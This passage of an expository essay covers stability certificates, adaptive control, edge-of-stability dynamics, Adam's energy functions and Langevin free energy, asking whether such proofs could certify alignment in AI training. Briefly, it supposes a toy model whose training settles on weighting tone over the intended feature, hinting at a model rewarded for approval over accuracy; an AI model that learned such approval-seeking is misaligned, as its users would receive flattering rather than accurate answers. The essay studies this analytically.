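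These are worst-case results, and a particular system may have structure that makes it easy to verify. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) reports a certificate for a line of 50 vehicles, some automated and some with human drivers. Many of the vehicles play equivalent roles, so the verifier can check one and reuse the result for the others. This took 1,108 seconds on average, while the full method had not finished after four hours. The same shortcut isn't available for a language model, because its parameters don't fall into a few groups of interchangeable copies.

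Another way to handle more variables is to accept statistical confidence instead of proof. *SCORE* (2026) uses a guided sample to estimate how bad the worst unseen state is likely to be, and it handled a system with 500 variables within ten minutes. In the same test, methods that combined neural networks with exact solvers handled at most two variables. But the 500-variable system was linear, and ordinary algebra can prove the stability of a linear system. The result shows that the sampling can run at that size, but not that it would find a rare failure in a complicated nonlinear system.

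All these certificates also depend on the equations used to describe the system's dynamics. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) approximates a machine's dynamics with a neural network, and a benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) does the same for a drone. This makes verification easier, but the proof covers the approximation, and it carries over to the real drone only if someone bounds the difference between the approximation and the drone's actual dynamics.

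### Controllers that learn while they run

In adaptive control the controller keeps learning during operation, so its estimates are part of the state. This is the closest that control engineering comes to the subject of AI training. The simplest case is a system dx/dt = θx + u with an unknown constant θ. The aim is to bring x to zero. The controller keeps an estimate a of θ and follows the rules

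u = −(a + k)x, da/dt = x²,

where k is a positive constant. If a were equal to θ, the first rule would give dx/dt = −kx, and x would decay to zero. The second rule raises the estimate for as long as x is away from zero. Take

V = x²/2 + (a − θ)²/2.

Then

dV/dt = x(θx − (a + k)x) + (a − θ)x² = −kx².

The terms containing the unknown error a − θ cancel, so the engineer can prove without knowing θ that V never rises. Therefore x and a stay bounded, and x tends to zero by LaSalle's principle.

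The estimate a need not converge to θ. Let θ = 2 and k = 1, and start at x = 1 and a = 0. The quantity x² + (a − 1)² stays at its starting value of 2. As a rises, x first grows to 1.41, then falls towards zero as a approaches 1 + √2, or about 2.414. V falls from 2.5 to a limit of 0.086. The proof therefore certifies good behaviour without certifying that the controller has learned the right value.

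The final estimate depends on the starting values. From x = 0.1 and a = 1.5, the estimate stops at 1.51, well short of the correct value of 2. The controller still works because k makes up for the error, and nothing in its behaviour would reveal that the estimate is wrong. But if an engineer then switches off learning and reduces k to 0.4 to save energy, dx/dt is about 0.09x and x grows. With the correct estimate, x would still decay.

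The estimate stops early because it updates only while x is away from zero, and successful control brings x to zero. Persistent excitation prevents this. It requires the integral of x² over every time window of some fixed length to stay above a fixed positive amount. Engineers can meet this condition by giving the controller a moving target or a nonzero one. If the controller has to hold x at 1 and updates a in proportion to the tracking error times x, the same kind of proof shows that a converges to 2.

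With several unknowns, the signal has to vary in every direction, or some combination of the unknowns gets no correction. The earlier two-feature model failed this way because its features were always equal. Maintaining excitation also prevents a system from resting at its target, since it must keep producing informative data.

### When the model leaves something out

The proof for the adaptive controller assumes that dx/dt = θx + u describes the system exactly. In 1985 Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein published simulations in which adaptive controllers with stability proofs went unstable. The simulated systems included fast dynamics that the designer's model left out, and every real machine has some dynamics of this kind. Certain rapidly varying commands or a small persistent disturbance could set off the instability.

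The scalar example shows how a disturbance can do this. Suppose the controller has settled at a = 2.414 when a constant push of 1 begins, so that dx/dt = θx + u + 1. The push keeps x from settling at zero, and since the estimate a rises at the rate x², it climbs without limit, reaching about 5 after 20 time units and 11.8 after 420. In the idealised model this does no harm, because a larger a only holds x closer to zero. But suppose the motor responds with a delay, modelled as two successive lags of 0.1 time units each. The system is then stable only while a is below 11.8. For most of the 420 time units before a reaches that limit, an observer would see the control improving. Beyond it, x oscillates more and more widely, and the larger swings drive a up even faster.

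Engineers responded by changing the update rules. One redesign, by Petros Ioannou and Petar Kokotović, adds a leak that pulls the estimate back towards zero. With da/dt = x² − 0.1a, the estimate under the constant push settles at about 2.87, far from the danger level, and x settles at 0.54. However, the leak also makes x settle at 0.32 instead of zero when there is no push. Other redesigns stop the updates when x is small enough to be noise, which requires a bound on the disturbance, or keep the estimate within a range the engineer knows to be safe, which requires a bound on θ. These methods typically guarantee that x stays within a bounded distance of its target, not that it converges to it.

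### Deep networks and safe reinforcement learning

Omkar Patil, Duc Le, Max Greene and Warren Dixon (2022) extended the adaptive approach to deep networks. They derived update rules for every layer from a Lyapunov function, so the network can learn while controlling a machine, and proved that the tracking error goes to zero. As in the scalar case, the weights need not converge to any particular values. The method requires a known target path and continuous measurement of the error, and neither is available for aligning a language model during training. Li and van Kampen (2025), in *Lyapunov Function-guided Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, use a Lyapunov candidate more modestly. They track how it changes in simulated flights to judge whether an online-learning flight controller is converging, while allowing for errors in the controller's predictions.

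One can also build the decrease into the model. In *Almost Surely Stable Deep Dynamics* (2021), Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues train a network to predict a system's next state, together with a Lyapunov function V. If a predicted state does not lower V enough, the model shrinks the prediction towards the target until it does. The model is then stable by construction and needs no separate verifier. For AI training, the analogue would be to reject or shrink every update that fails to lower a measure of misalignment. This would remove the need to prove a decrease, but developers lack such a measure.

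Lyapunov conditions often serve as filters in reinforcement learning. *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) starts with an agent that was trained on recorded data and may face different conditions in use. Before acting, the agent generates several possible continuations using a learned model of its environment. The method keeps those that meet a Lyapunov condition and gives the agent a safe segment as an example to follow, without changing its parameters. In simulated robotics tasks, this cut penalties and failures by up to half while maintaining or improving the agent's reward.

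This method uses a Lyapunov condition, but the evidence for it is empirical. Its function is low where the agent's estimated behaviour is common and high where it is rare, so it measures familiarity. Familiar behaviour is safe only if the recorded data cover safe conduct well, and the imagined paths are only as accurate as the learned model.

### The case for control theory in alignment

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment research. Perrier objects that much of this research consists of observations about particular models, and that these observations are hard to generalise or compare. Perrier divides an AI system into ten layers, from hardware to government policy, and asks researchers to specify what they can measure and control at each layer and how the layers affect one another.

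A toy model links two of these layers. The parameters w change by w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise, where u is the update the developer chooses, and a safety score y is a known linear function of w plus more noise. Standard control theory gives the best updates for steering w towards a target w\*. In one dimension, if each update removes half the remaining gap and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the parameter eventually fluctuates around w\* with a typical error of about 0.12. The mathematics is sound, but the model assumes that the developer knows w\* and how the score depends on the parameters, and nobody knows either of these for a language model.

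Perrier responds to the objection that control methods are infeasible for large AI systems by arguing that stochastic control can give high-probability bounds when absolute guarantees are unattainable. Control theory could also help to estimate how uncertain one's control is. High-probability bounds are a good answer to the worry that training is noisy. They are a less convincing answer to the lack of a model of the system, because a probability bound also depends on knowing how updates change behaviour. The simulations by Rohrs and colleagues show that a guarantee can fail when its proof relies on a slightly wrong model. Control theory also does not determine which behaviour the system should be steered towards.

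The practice of attaching measurable limits to a guarantee carries over best. The hand-made pendulum certificate holds while V is below 2.14 and the motor can deliver its torque. An engineer can monitor both conditions and switch to a backup controller if either fails. A developer could similarly specify the range of data, step sizes and measured behaviours for which a claim about training is supposed to hold, and pause the run when it leaves that range. The developer would still need evidence that the claim is true inside the range, but would at least know when the claim no longer applied.

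## The training loss as a Lyapunov function

An engineer who certifies a pendulum controller has to search for V. Anyone who trains a neural network already has a candidate, the loss. Since dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) under gradient flow, the chain rule gives

dL/dt = ∇L(θ)·dθ/dt = −|∇L(θ)|².

The loss falls at every moment unless the gradient is zero. Parameter settings with zero gradient are called critical points, and they can be minima, maxima or saddles. A saddle is a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others.

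Most losses cannot go below zero, which limits how long the gradient can stay large. Integrating the equation shows that the squared gradient, integrated over time, is at most the starting loss. If training starts at a loss of 3, the squared gradient can exceed 0.01 for at most 300 units of time in total. If the path also stays bounded, LaSalle's principle shows that it approaches the set of critical points, but nothing stronger follows from the derivative alone.

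A very small network shows how much that leaves open. It multiplies its input by one weight, x, and then by another, y. If the output for an input of 1 should be 1, the loss is

L = ½(xy − 1)².

Every point on the curve xy = 1 is a minimum with zero loss, and the origin is a saddle with a loss of 0.5. Gradient flow keeps x² − y² constant, so the endpoint depends on the starting point. From (2, 0) the path ends at about (2.06, 0.49), and from (1, 0) at about (1.27, 0.79). From (1, −1) it converges to the saddle, even though the loss falls all the way. A tiny random displacement would let it escape, so a saddle of this kind rarely traps real training. Larger networks can also have local minima with a high loss, and the equation for dL/dt does not rule them out.

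### Bounded paths that never settle on a point

A path can approach a set of critical points without converging to any one of them. In 2005 Pierre-Antoine Absil, Robert Mahony and Benjamin Andrews constructed a smooth function on the plane where this happens. Its graph has a groove that spirals outwards towards the circle of radius 1, where every point is critical. A path in the groove at distance r from the centre has turned through 1/(1 − r²) radians, which is about 5 at r = 0.9, 50 at r = 0.99 and 500, or 80 full turns, at r = 0.999. The loss falls throughout and the gradient tends to zero, but the path circles forever. If a network did this, its parameters would keep changing long after its loss had become practically constant.

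The Łojasiewicz inequality excludes such spirals. Near a critical point θ\*, it requires

|∇L(θ)| ≥ c·|L(θ) − L(θ\*)|^(1−a)

for some c > 0 and some exponent a that is positive and at most ½. In other words, the gradient may not become too small compared with the loss still to be lost. Write g for this remaining loss. Then

d(gᵃ)/dt = −a·g^(a−1)·|∇L|² ≤ −ac·|∇L|.

Since |∇L| is the speed at which the parameters move, they can travel at most gᵃ/(ac) further. This distance is finite, so they cannot circle a ring forever. On the spiral, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the loss, which is too fast for the inequality to hold with any positive a.

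Stanisław Łojasiewicz proved the inequality for analytic functions, which have a convergent power series around every point. Barakat and Bianchi (2018) point out in *Convergence and Dynamical Behavior of the ADAM Algorithm for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* that it also holds for semialgebraic functions, which can be described with finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. A network built from smooth analytic functions such as tanh has an analytic loss under the usual objectives, so every bounded gradient-flow path converges to a single critical point. Many networks have kinks and need an extended version of the inequality, but the spiral mainly shows a gap in the general argument and is unlikely in real training.

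### Losses whose minimum is at infinity

Boundedness is a more practical problem. Classifiers and language models usually train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Take one parameter w and let the model give the right answer a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−w)). The loss is then

L = log(1 + exp(−w)).

The loss log(1 + exp(-w)) falls toward zero as w grows but is always positive, so no finite w minimizes it. Gradient flow gives dw/dt = 1/(1 + exp(w)), and a path that starts at w = 0 satisfies w + exp(w) = t + 1. The parameter grows ever more slowly but never stops, reaching 4.57 at time 100 and 9.21 at time 10,000, while the loss drops to about 0.01 and then 0.0001.

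The same thing happens whenever a model can separate the training data perfectly, since scaling up its outputs always lowers the loss. LaSalle's principle and the Łojasiewicz argument do not apply here because both require a bounded path. Ordinary text is rarely separable because the same opening can continue in many ways, but a small fine-tuning set may well be. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, which restores a finite minimum. With a penalty of 0.005w², the minimum in this model is at w ≈ 3.36. The Lyapunov function is then the loss plus the penalty.

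### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition and very wide networks

None of these results says how long convergence takes or how low the loss gets. Both answers follow from a stronger condition, named after Łojasiewicz and Boris Polyak. It requires

½|∇L(θ)|² ≥ μ(L(θ) − L\*)

throughout some region, where L\* is the lowest possible loss and μ is a positive constant. Putting this into the equation for dL/dt gives

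d(L − L\*)/dt ≤ −2μ(L − L\*),

so the gap L − L\* shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2μt). Every critical point in the region must be a global minimum, because a zero gradient forces L = L\*. There may still be many such minima. The two-feature loss from the second section satisfies the condition with μ = 2, and training on it still converged to the wrong model.

For the small network above, ½|∇L|² equals (x² + y²)L, so the condition holds as long as x² + y² stays at or above μ, and it fails near the saddle at the origin. The same calculation works for any network with a squared loss. Let e be the list of errors on the training examples and J the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each parameter. Then L = ½|e|² and ∇L = Jᵀe, so ½|∇L|² is at least L times the smallest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, K = JJᵀ.

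In a very wide network K hardly changes during training. An example is a network that combines N copies of the small one and has output (x₁y₁ + … + x_N·y_N)/√N. Its K is a single number, the average of xᵢ² + yᵢ², and under gradient flow it changes at a rate of −4/N times the error times the output. With 10,000 copies and weights of size about 1, each weight needs to move only about 0.005 to change the output by 1. K therefore stays close to its starting value of 2, the condition holds along the whole path, and the loss falls to zero exponentially fast. With many training examples, the argument also requires the smallest eigenvalue of K to be positive at the start. Wide networks with random starting weights usually meet this requirement if the examples are distinct.

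This regime describes the training of practical networks badly. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness of the loss, which is its largest curvature in any direction (formally, the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives). In the infinitely wide limit, the Hessian barely changes during training. But when they trained VGG, a standard image-recognition network, by gradient flow, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2227.6. The rise was smaller in wider networks, as the theory predicts, but networks of ordinary size were far from the limit.

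Large language models also have too few parameters for the smallest eigenvalue of K to be positive. This requires at least as many parameters as training outputs, and developers usually train language models on many more words than the models have parameters.

### When a step is too long

Gradient descent moves in steps of finite size, and a step can overshoot. For the one-parameter loss L = sw²/2, where s is the curvature, an update with step size η is

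w ← w − ηsw = (1 − ηs)w.

The loss falls only if 1 − ηs lies between −1 and 1, that is, if ηs is below 2. With s = 10, a step size of 0.1 reaches the minimum in one update. A step size of 0.21 multiplies w by −1.1, so w jumps back and forth across the minimum and the loss grows by 21% per step.

The threshold 2/η also governs losses that are not quadratic. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, gives an exact formula for the change in loss over one step d:

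L(after) − L(before) = −|d|²·(2 − ηr)/(2η),

where r is an average of the curvature along the step. The loss falls if r is below 2/η and rises if r is above it. Textbook convergence proofs assume that the sharpness stays below 2/η, which guarantees a fall at every step.

Cohen and colleagues showed in 2021 that this assumption usually fails. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes the gradient on all the training data and so has no sampling noise. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 units and learned to classify 5,000 small photographs. With a step size of η = 0.01, the sharpness rose until it crossed the threshold of 2/η = 200. The parameters then began to jump back and forth along the sharpest direction, further each time, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. The sharpness hovered at or just above 2/η, and the loss went up and down from step to step but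 kept falling over longer spans, although standard theory would predict divergence. The pattern recurred across architectures and tasks, and they named it the edge of stability.

A small enough step size avoids the problem but slows training. In one comparison, training took 3,700 steps at a stable step size and 1,000 at a larger one. For VGG, keeping a sharpness of 2227.6 below the threshold would require a step size under 0.0009. Cohen and colleagues judged that, for standard networks on this kind of task, stable step sizes were too small to be reasonable. The loss, though a Lyapunov function for gradient flow, isn't one for the updates that developers would use.

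### Why the oscillations do not grow without limit

The oscillations themselves bring the sharpness back down. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, studies this in a valley with steep walls and a gently sloping floor. A stripped-down version has the loss

L = ½yx² − εy,

where x is the position across the valley, y is the position along it, and ε is small. The curvature across the valley is y, so the valley narrows as training moves down the slope. The updates are

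x ← (1 − ηy)x, y ← y + η(ε − x²/2).

While y is below 2/η, x shrinks and y rises slowly. Once y passes 2/η, x changes sign at each step and grows. When x² exceeds 2ε, the second update lowers y until the curvature falls back below 2/η, and x shrinks again.

One can ask whether this cycle dies out by looking for a Lyapunov function of its own. With v = y − 2/η, the quantity

v²/2 + x²/4 − (ε/2)·ln(x²)

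is constant to a first approximation. The stripped-down cycle therefore neither settles nor grows, and smaller terms in the loss decide what happens over long periods. Berthier calculates their effect and finds that the energy of the fluctuations can fall or rise. His main example adds a cubic term, which damps the cycle, and a slight slope across the valley. With η = 0.3, the path then settles at y = 2/η ≈ 6.67 after some fluctuations. The slope matters because, without it, a path with x exactly zero never oscillates, and y climbs past the threshold forever.

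Litman addresses a broader question, namely why training should reach 2/η at all. Adding up his formula over a whole run shows that the average curvature along the steps, weighted by their squared lengths, equals

2/η − 2(total fall in loss)/(sum of squared step lengths).

With η = 0.5, a fall in loss of 2 and squared step lengths that add up to 100, the average curvature is 3.96, close to the threshold of 4. Litman, in a single-author preprint, calls the threshold a global attractor. But under the formula, the average approaches 2/η only if the sum of the squared lengths grows without limit. In the earlier quadratic with s = 10 and η = 0.1, training from w = 1 takes one step of length 1, and the loss falls by 5. The average is then 20 − 10 = 10, the curvature of the quadratic itself. The formula does not explain why a network's loss landscape keeps the steps long.

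Proofs of actual convergence at the edge cover small models. Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, considers losses of the form l(xy), like the small two-weight network, where l has a minimum at z\*. He requires that

3·l‴(z\*)² − l⁗(z\*)·l″(z\*) > 0,

where the primes count derivatives. If training starts close enough to a minimum whose sharpness is slightly above 2/η, and η is small enough, it converges. The product xy first settles into a jump between two values. It then drifts towards flatter minima as the jump narrows, and it converges once the sharpness is just below 2/η.

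Cross-entropy for a yes-or-no question meets the condition if the answer in the data is sometimes yes and sometimes no. If the answer is always yes, the minimum is at infinity, as in the example with log(1 + exp(−w)). Gan notes that the curvature vanishes there, so the edge of stability is only temporary in logistic regression on separable data. The squared loss ½(xy − 1)² gives exactly zero, so the theorem does not cover it, although Gan cites other papers that prove convergence for it directly.

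*A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) extends the approach to a general set of minima and recovers Gan's condition as a special case. Its criterion is the sign of the first Lyapunov coefficient, which determines whether a stable two-step oscillation appears when the step size slightly exceeds the threshold. Such an oscillation would prevent divergence. Despite its name, the coefficient is a number and not a Lyapunov function. Like Gan's theorem, the result describes behaviour near minima and does not show that a large network gets near one.

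### A smoothed path on which the loss does fall

Averaging out the oscillations gives a way to recover a falling quantity without following every jump. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, derive an equation for the smoothed path of gradient descent, which they call the central flow. If the parameters jump a distance x to either side of a central point along the sharpest direction, the gradient they encounter contains a term proportional to x and a term ½x²∇S, where S is the sharpness. The first term cancels over successive jumps, but the second never changes sign. The smoothed path w therefore follows

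dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)],

where σ² is the average of x². Below the threshold σ² is zero, and the central flow is just gradient flow. At the threshold, σ² takes whatever value stops the sharpness from rising further. This removes from the motion the part that would have raised the sharpness.

Suppose the downhill direction −∇L is (3, 4) and the sharpness increases only along the first coordinate. The central flow then moves along (0, 4), and the loss falls at a rate of 16η, compared with 25η under gradient flow. Cohen and colleagues prove in general that the loss never rises along the central flow and never falls faster than it would under gradient flow from the same point. They call the loss on this path "a valid potential function", so the smoothing does restore a Lyapunov-like quantity.

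However, the loss a developer measures is higher than this quantity, because the actual parameters sit on the valley walls rather than on the floor. With one oscillating direction, the average measured loss exceeds the central-flow loss by about σ²/η, so it can rise while the central-flow loss falls if σ² grows.

The central flow can also stop at a point that is not a critical point of the loss. In Berthier's valley, it stops at y = 2/η even though the floor still slopes downwards, because moving further would raise the sharpness. Such an equilibrium exists only for one step size. In the 2021 experiments, Cohen and colleagues cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 mid-run, and the sharpness immediately began to rise again. Developers routinely lower the step size during a run, and a convergence proof for one step size would not cover such runs.

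The loss provably falls along the central flow, but Cohen, Damian and colleagues derived the flow's equation informally, so its link to real training is not rigorous. In their tests on several architectures, the equation predicted the smoothed training path well. The match was worse with large step sizes, after large spikes in the loss, and with cross-entropy rather than squared error. Both the proof and the tests concern full-batch training.

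Berthier gives a partial justification, arguing that the central flow is the limit of gradient descent as the slope ε along the valley floor tends to zero. Three timescales separate in this limit. With ε = 0.0001, the parameters jump across the valley at every step, the sharpness fluctuates over about a hundred steps, and the drift along the valley takes about ten thousand. Berthier calls his results conjectures with strong supporting evidence. They assume that the limiting path stays at or below the threshold, and he notes that artificial examples can violate this assumption.

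### Energy functions for momentum and Adam

Developers rarely use plain gradient descent. With momentum, the parameters behave like a heavy ball with velocity v and friction γ:

dθ/dt = v, dv/dt = −γv − ∇L(θ).

The ball can roll uphill, so the loss alone is no longer a Lyapunov function. The energy E = L + ½|v|² is one, since the terms with ∇L cancel and leave dE/dt = −γ|v|². For example, if L = w²/2, γ = 0.2 and the ball is released at w = 1, the loss drops from 0.5 to 0 as the ball crosses the bottom, then climbs to about 0.27 on the other side, while the energy never rises. As with the pendulum with friction, LaSalle's principle shows that bounded paths approach the set of critical points and that the velocity tends to zero. Finite steps again limit the result. With a momentum parameter β, the stability threshold on a quadratic is (2 + 2β)/η, and in the 2021 experiments the sharpness rose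 to this level and stayed there.

Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers for neural networks, keeps two running averages for each parameter. One is an average m of recent gradients, and the other is an average q of their squares. Each step is proportional to m/√q, so parameters with persistently large gradients take relatively smaller steps. Huffman and Cohen (2026), in *Long-Time Behavior of Zero-Noise Mean-Field Adam*, study the continuous-time version

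dθ/dt = −m/√(q + ε), dm/dt = ρ₁(g − m), dq/dt = ρ₂(g² − q),

where g is the current gradient, ρ₁ and ρ₂ set how fast the averages change, and ε is now a small constant that prevents division by zero. For one parameter, the energy is

E = L + m²/(2ρ₁√(q + ε)).

Differentiating it along the equations gives

dE/dt = −(m²/√(q + ε))·[1 + (ρ₂/4ρ₁)·(g² − q)/(q + ε)].

The last fraction is always above −1 because g² cannot be negative. So if ρ₂ ≤ 4ρ₁, the bracket is positive and E never rises. Adam's default settings meet this condition, since ρ₂ is a hundredth of ρ₁. Huffman and Cohen credit this type of energy to Belotto da Silva and Gazeau, whose *A general system of differential equations to model first order adaptive algorithms* (2018) also describes a case in which the energy always increases and the equations do not converge to a minimum.

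If every component of the gradient is at most K in size, the condition relaxes to ρ₂ ≤ 4ρ₁(1 + ε/K²). Huffman and Cohen prove that this bound cannot be improved. For every choice of rates outside it, they construct a three-parameter system that repeats the same path forever from suitable starting values of the running averages. Within the bound, they study a two-layer network with infinitely many neurons and a penalty on large weights, and show that the distribution of the neurons' parameters converges to a set of equilibria, which need not have the lowest loss.

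Barakat and Bianchi include random batches and a correction for starting the averages at zero, two features of practical Adam that this model leaves out. Their energy decreases under the same condition on the rates, if the loss grows without limit as the parameters do. In continuous time, the loss can rise temporarily but never returns to its starting value, and under the Łojasiewicz inequality the parameters converge to a single critical point. In actual updates with a fixed step size and noisy gradients, the parameters keep moving. For this case, Barakat and Bianchi show only that the parameters spend nearly all their time near critical points when the step size is very small.

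*Modeling AdaGrad, RMSProp, and Adam with Integro-Differential Equations* (2024) gives a Lyapunov result for Adam on strongly convex losses, which have a single bowl-shaped minimum. Even for these losses, the proof needs an assumption that does not follow from the shape of the loss.

Adam can behave differently from its continuous-time equations even on a quadratic loss. Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, prove that full-batch Adam can cycle forever on such a loss. Without momentum, and ignoring ε, the parameter jumps between +η/2 and −η/2. The gradient then has the same size at every step, so dividing by √q always produces a step of length η. With η = 0.001, the parameter alternates between 0.0005 and −0.0005, even if gradient descent with the same η would converge to zero. When the oscillation is smaller, q gradually shrinks and the steps lengthen, and when it is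 larger, q grows and the steps shorten. The cycle does not appear in the continuous-time proofs because its width is proportional to η, which goes to zero in the continuous-time limit.

Such a small cycle would seldom matter by itself, but the same feedback operates in real networks. Fong and Yang found that gradients repeatedly reversed direction in networks up to the size of GPT-2 medium, an early language model. With momentum, no single measure of distance shrinks at every step, even below the stability threshold, so they had to use a Lyapunov function that adapts during training. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) derives central flows for momentum and Adam. In tests on representative networks, these flows closely tracked the real runs, including when training reached the edge.

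Adam can also settle at the wrong point. In 2018 Sashank Reddi and colleagues published an example with one parameter x between −1 and 1, in which the gradient repeats a cycle of one large positive value and two values of −1. Let the large value be 3. The average gradient is then +1/3, so x should move down to −1. Suppose Adam uses no momentum and keeps only 10% of its old squared-gradient average, q, at each step. After the gradient of 3, q is about 8.2, and Adam moves x by −3/√8.2, or −1.05 step sizes. Over the next two steps q drops to about 1.7 and then 1.1, and x moves up by 0.76 and then 0.97 step sizes. The net movement is +0.68 step sizes per cycle, so x ends up near +1, where the average loss is highest.

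A longer memory would fix this particular case, because q would then be nearly the same at all three steps. But Reddi and colleagues showed that for any fixed settings in the usual range, there is a problem on which Adam fails. *From Adam to Adam-Like Lagrangians* (2026) links such failures to the exponential rate at which Adam discounts old gradients. These failures do not contradict the energy results, which assume that the averages change little from one step to the next. That assumption is reasonable for many runs, but a certificate would require checking it for the run in question.

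### Which low-loss point

If someone closed these gaps and proved that a real run converges and avoids saddles and poor local minima, we would know that the run ends somewhere in the set of parameter settings with a low loss. For the small network, this set is the curve xy = 1, and the endpoint depends on both the starting point and the step size. From (2, 0), gradient flow ends at about (2.06, 0.49), where the sharpness is 4.47. Gradient descent with η = 0.5 would be unstable there because the sharpness exceeds its threshold of 4. From the same start, it ends at about (1.46, 0.68), where the sharpness is 2.6.

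Both endpoints multiply the input by 1, so the difference between them is harmless. In a larger network it may not be, as in the two-feature example. Cohen, Damian and colleagues note that the learning rate and similar settings can affect a model's robustness and its performance on new data. Gan cites studies in which flatter minima were associated with better performance on new data, but those studies measured how well models did the trained task, not what they do when accuracy and approval conflict. The loss is equally low throughout the set, so a proof that uses the loss as V would show convergence to the set as a whole, not to a particular point in it.

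## Noisy training and free energy

A proof based on the loss leaves open which low-loss point a run reaches. When the updates are random, a run never comes to rest at one point, and the natural question is how likely it is to be in each region of parameter space. The simplest model is Langevin dynamics, which is gradient flow plus noise that has the same strength everywhere and in every direction:

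dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(2T) dB.

Here B is Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk, and the temperature T sets the strength of the noise. Imagine training a huge number of copies with independent noise, and let p(θ) be the density of copies at θ. The copies drift downhill while the noise spreads them from crowded regions into empty ones, so p follows the Fokker–Planck equation

∂p/∂t = ∇·[p∇(L + T ln p)].

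### Why free energy falls

For continuous parameters, the free energy from the first section, average loss minus T times entropy, becomes

F(p) = ∫pL dθ + T∫p ln p dθ.

A small change in p changes F by the integral of L + T ln p times that change. (A constant also appears, but it cancels because the total probability stays at 1.) Inserting the Fokker–Planck equation and integrating by parts gives

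dF/dt = −∫p|∇(L + T ln p)|² dθ.

This has the same form as dL/dt = −|∇L|² for gradient flow. F falls until L + T ln p is constant, which happens only at the Gibbs distribution

q(θ) = exp(−L(θ)/T)/Z,

where the number Z makes the total probability 1. Substituting L = −T ln q − T ln Z into F gives the relation from the first section, F(p) − F(q) = T·D(p‖q), and p converges to q.

This is the strongest convergence result that an entropy argument gives for training, but its conditions are strict. The loss and the temperature must stay fixed, the steps must be infinitely small, and the noise must be uniform and independent of the past. The loss must also grow fast enough far from the origin for Z to be finite. Without a penalty on large weights, the loss log(1 + exp(−w)) does not, so no Gibbs distribution exists and the copies drift and spread forever.

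Noisy training can still converge to a misaligned distribution. In the two-feature model, the aligned setting is (1, 0). With a penalty of 0.005(w₁² + w₂²) and T = 0.0001, the Gibbs distribution is centred near (0.5, 0.5), and w₂, the weight on tone, has a standard deviation of about 0.07. Free energy falls wherever training starts, but in the limit only about one copy in a hundred million has a w₂ within 0.1 of zero.

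To use the theorem as a certificate, a developer would need to know the aligned set's probability under q. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities of any set under p and q differ by at most √(D/2). If the aligned set had probability 99.9% under q and D had dropped to 0.0002, at least 98.9% of the copies would be aligned. For a large network, nobody knows how to compute the aligned set's probability under q.

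### How long convergence takes

The log-Sobolev inequality supplies a rate. It requires that, for some α > 0 and every p,

D(p‖q) ≤ (1/2α)·∫p|∇ln(p/q)|² dθ.

Under Langevin dynamics, D falls at a rate of T times this integral, so the inequality implies that D shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2αTt). The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition similarly guarantees exponential convergence, but for single paths rather than distributions. For the bowl L = sw²/2, α is s/T, so the rate 2αT is 2s at any temperature.

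*Poincaré and logarithmic Sobolev inequalities by decomposition of the energy landscape* (Menz and Schlichting, 2012) calculates α at low temperature for a loss with several minima. The copies quickly settle around nearby minima but then have to cross barriers, which makes α exponentially small. Crossing a barrier of height h takes a time of order exp(h/T), which is about 22,000 units when h/T is 10 and 5 × 10²¹ when it is 50. At a step size of 0.001, 22,000 units are 22 million updates.

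The Eyring–Kramers formula gives the factor in front of the exponential. With one parameter it is 2π/√(ab), where a is the curvature at the bottom of the well and b is the size of the curvature at the top of the barrier. The loss L = (w² − 1)²/4 has wells at −1 and 1 and a barrier of height 0.25 between them. At T = 0.025 the mean crossing time is about 98,000 units. If every copy starts in the left-hand well, D drops within a few units to about ln 2, or 0.69, because the copies occupy only half of the Gibbs distribution. After that it falls slowly, to about 0.64 after 1,000 units and 0.39 after 10,000. A developer who could measure free energy would see it almost level off and might wrongly conclude that training had converged.

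Barriers can also keep a system in a good region. *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells* (Wang and Zhu, 2026) is motivated by the question of how long a learned behaviour persists under continued noisy training. Neural networks usually have connected sets of minima, where the curvature is zero in some directions and the ordinary formula therefore fails. Wang and Zhu prove a version for two separate sets of zero-loss minima. In the simplest case, k flat directions multiply the waiting time by T^(−k/2), up to a constant factor, so four flat directions make it about 10,000 times longer at T = 0.01.

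The proof requires uniform noise, a periodic parameter space and a single ordinary saddle between the two sets. It also gives only the mean waiting time. If waiting times follow an exponential distribution, as they approximately do at low temperature, a mean of 98,000 units implies about a 1% chance of leaving within 1,000 units. Wang and Zhu stress that someone must first check that the two sets correspond to different behaviours, since different parameters can represent the same model.

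### What the limit favours

At low temperature, the Gibbs distribution gives each well a probability proportional to

exp(−L_min/T)/√(det H),

where L_min is the loss at the bottom and det H is the product of the curvatures there. Take two equally deep wells in one dimension, with curvatures 1 and 100. Their probabilities are in the ratio 1 to 0.1, so the wide well holds about 91%. With n parameters, all with curvature 1 in one well and 100 in the other, the ratio is 10ⁿ to 1. The wide well then holds 99% in two dimensions and 99.9% in three.

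The narrow well would have to be deeper by nT ln 10, or about 2.3nT, to hold as much probability as the wide one. With a thousand parameters and T = 0.0001, the difference in depth is 0.23. Entropy can therefore make a region more probable even when its loss is visibly higher.

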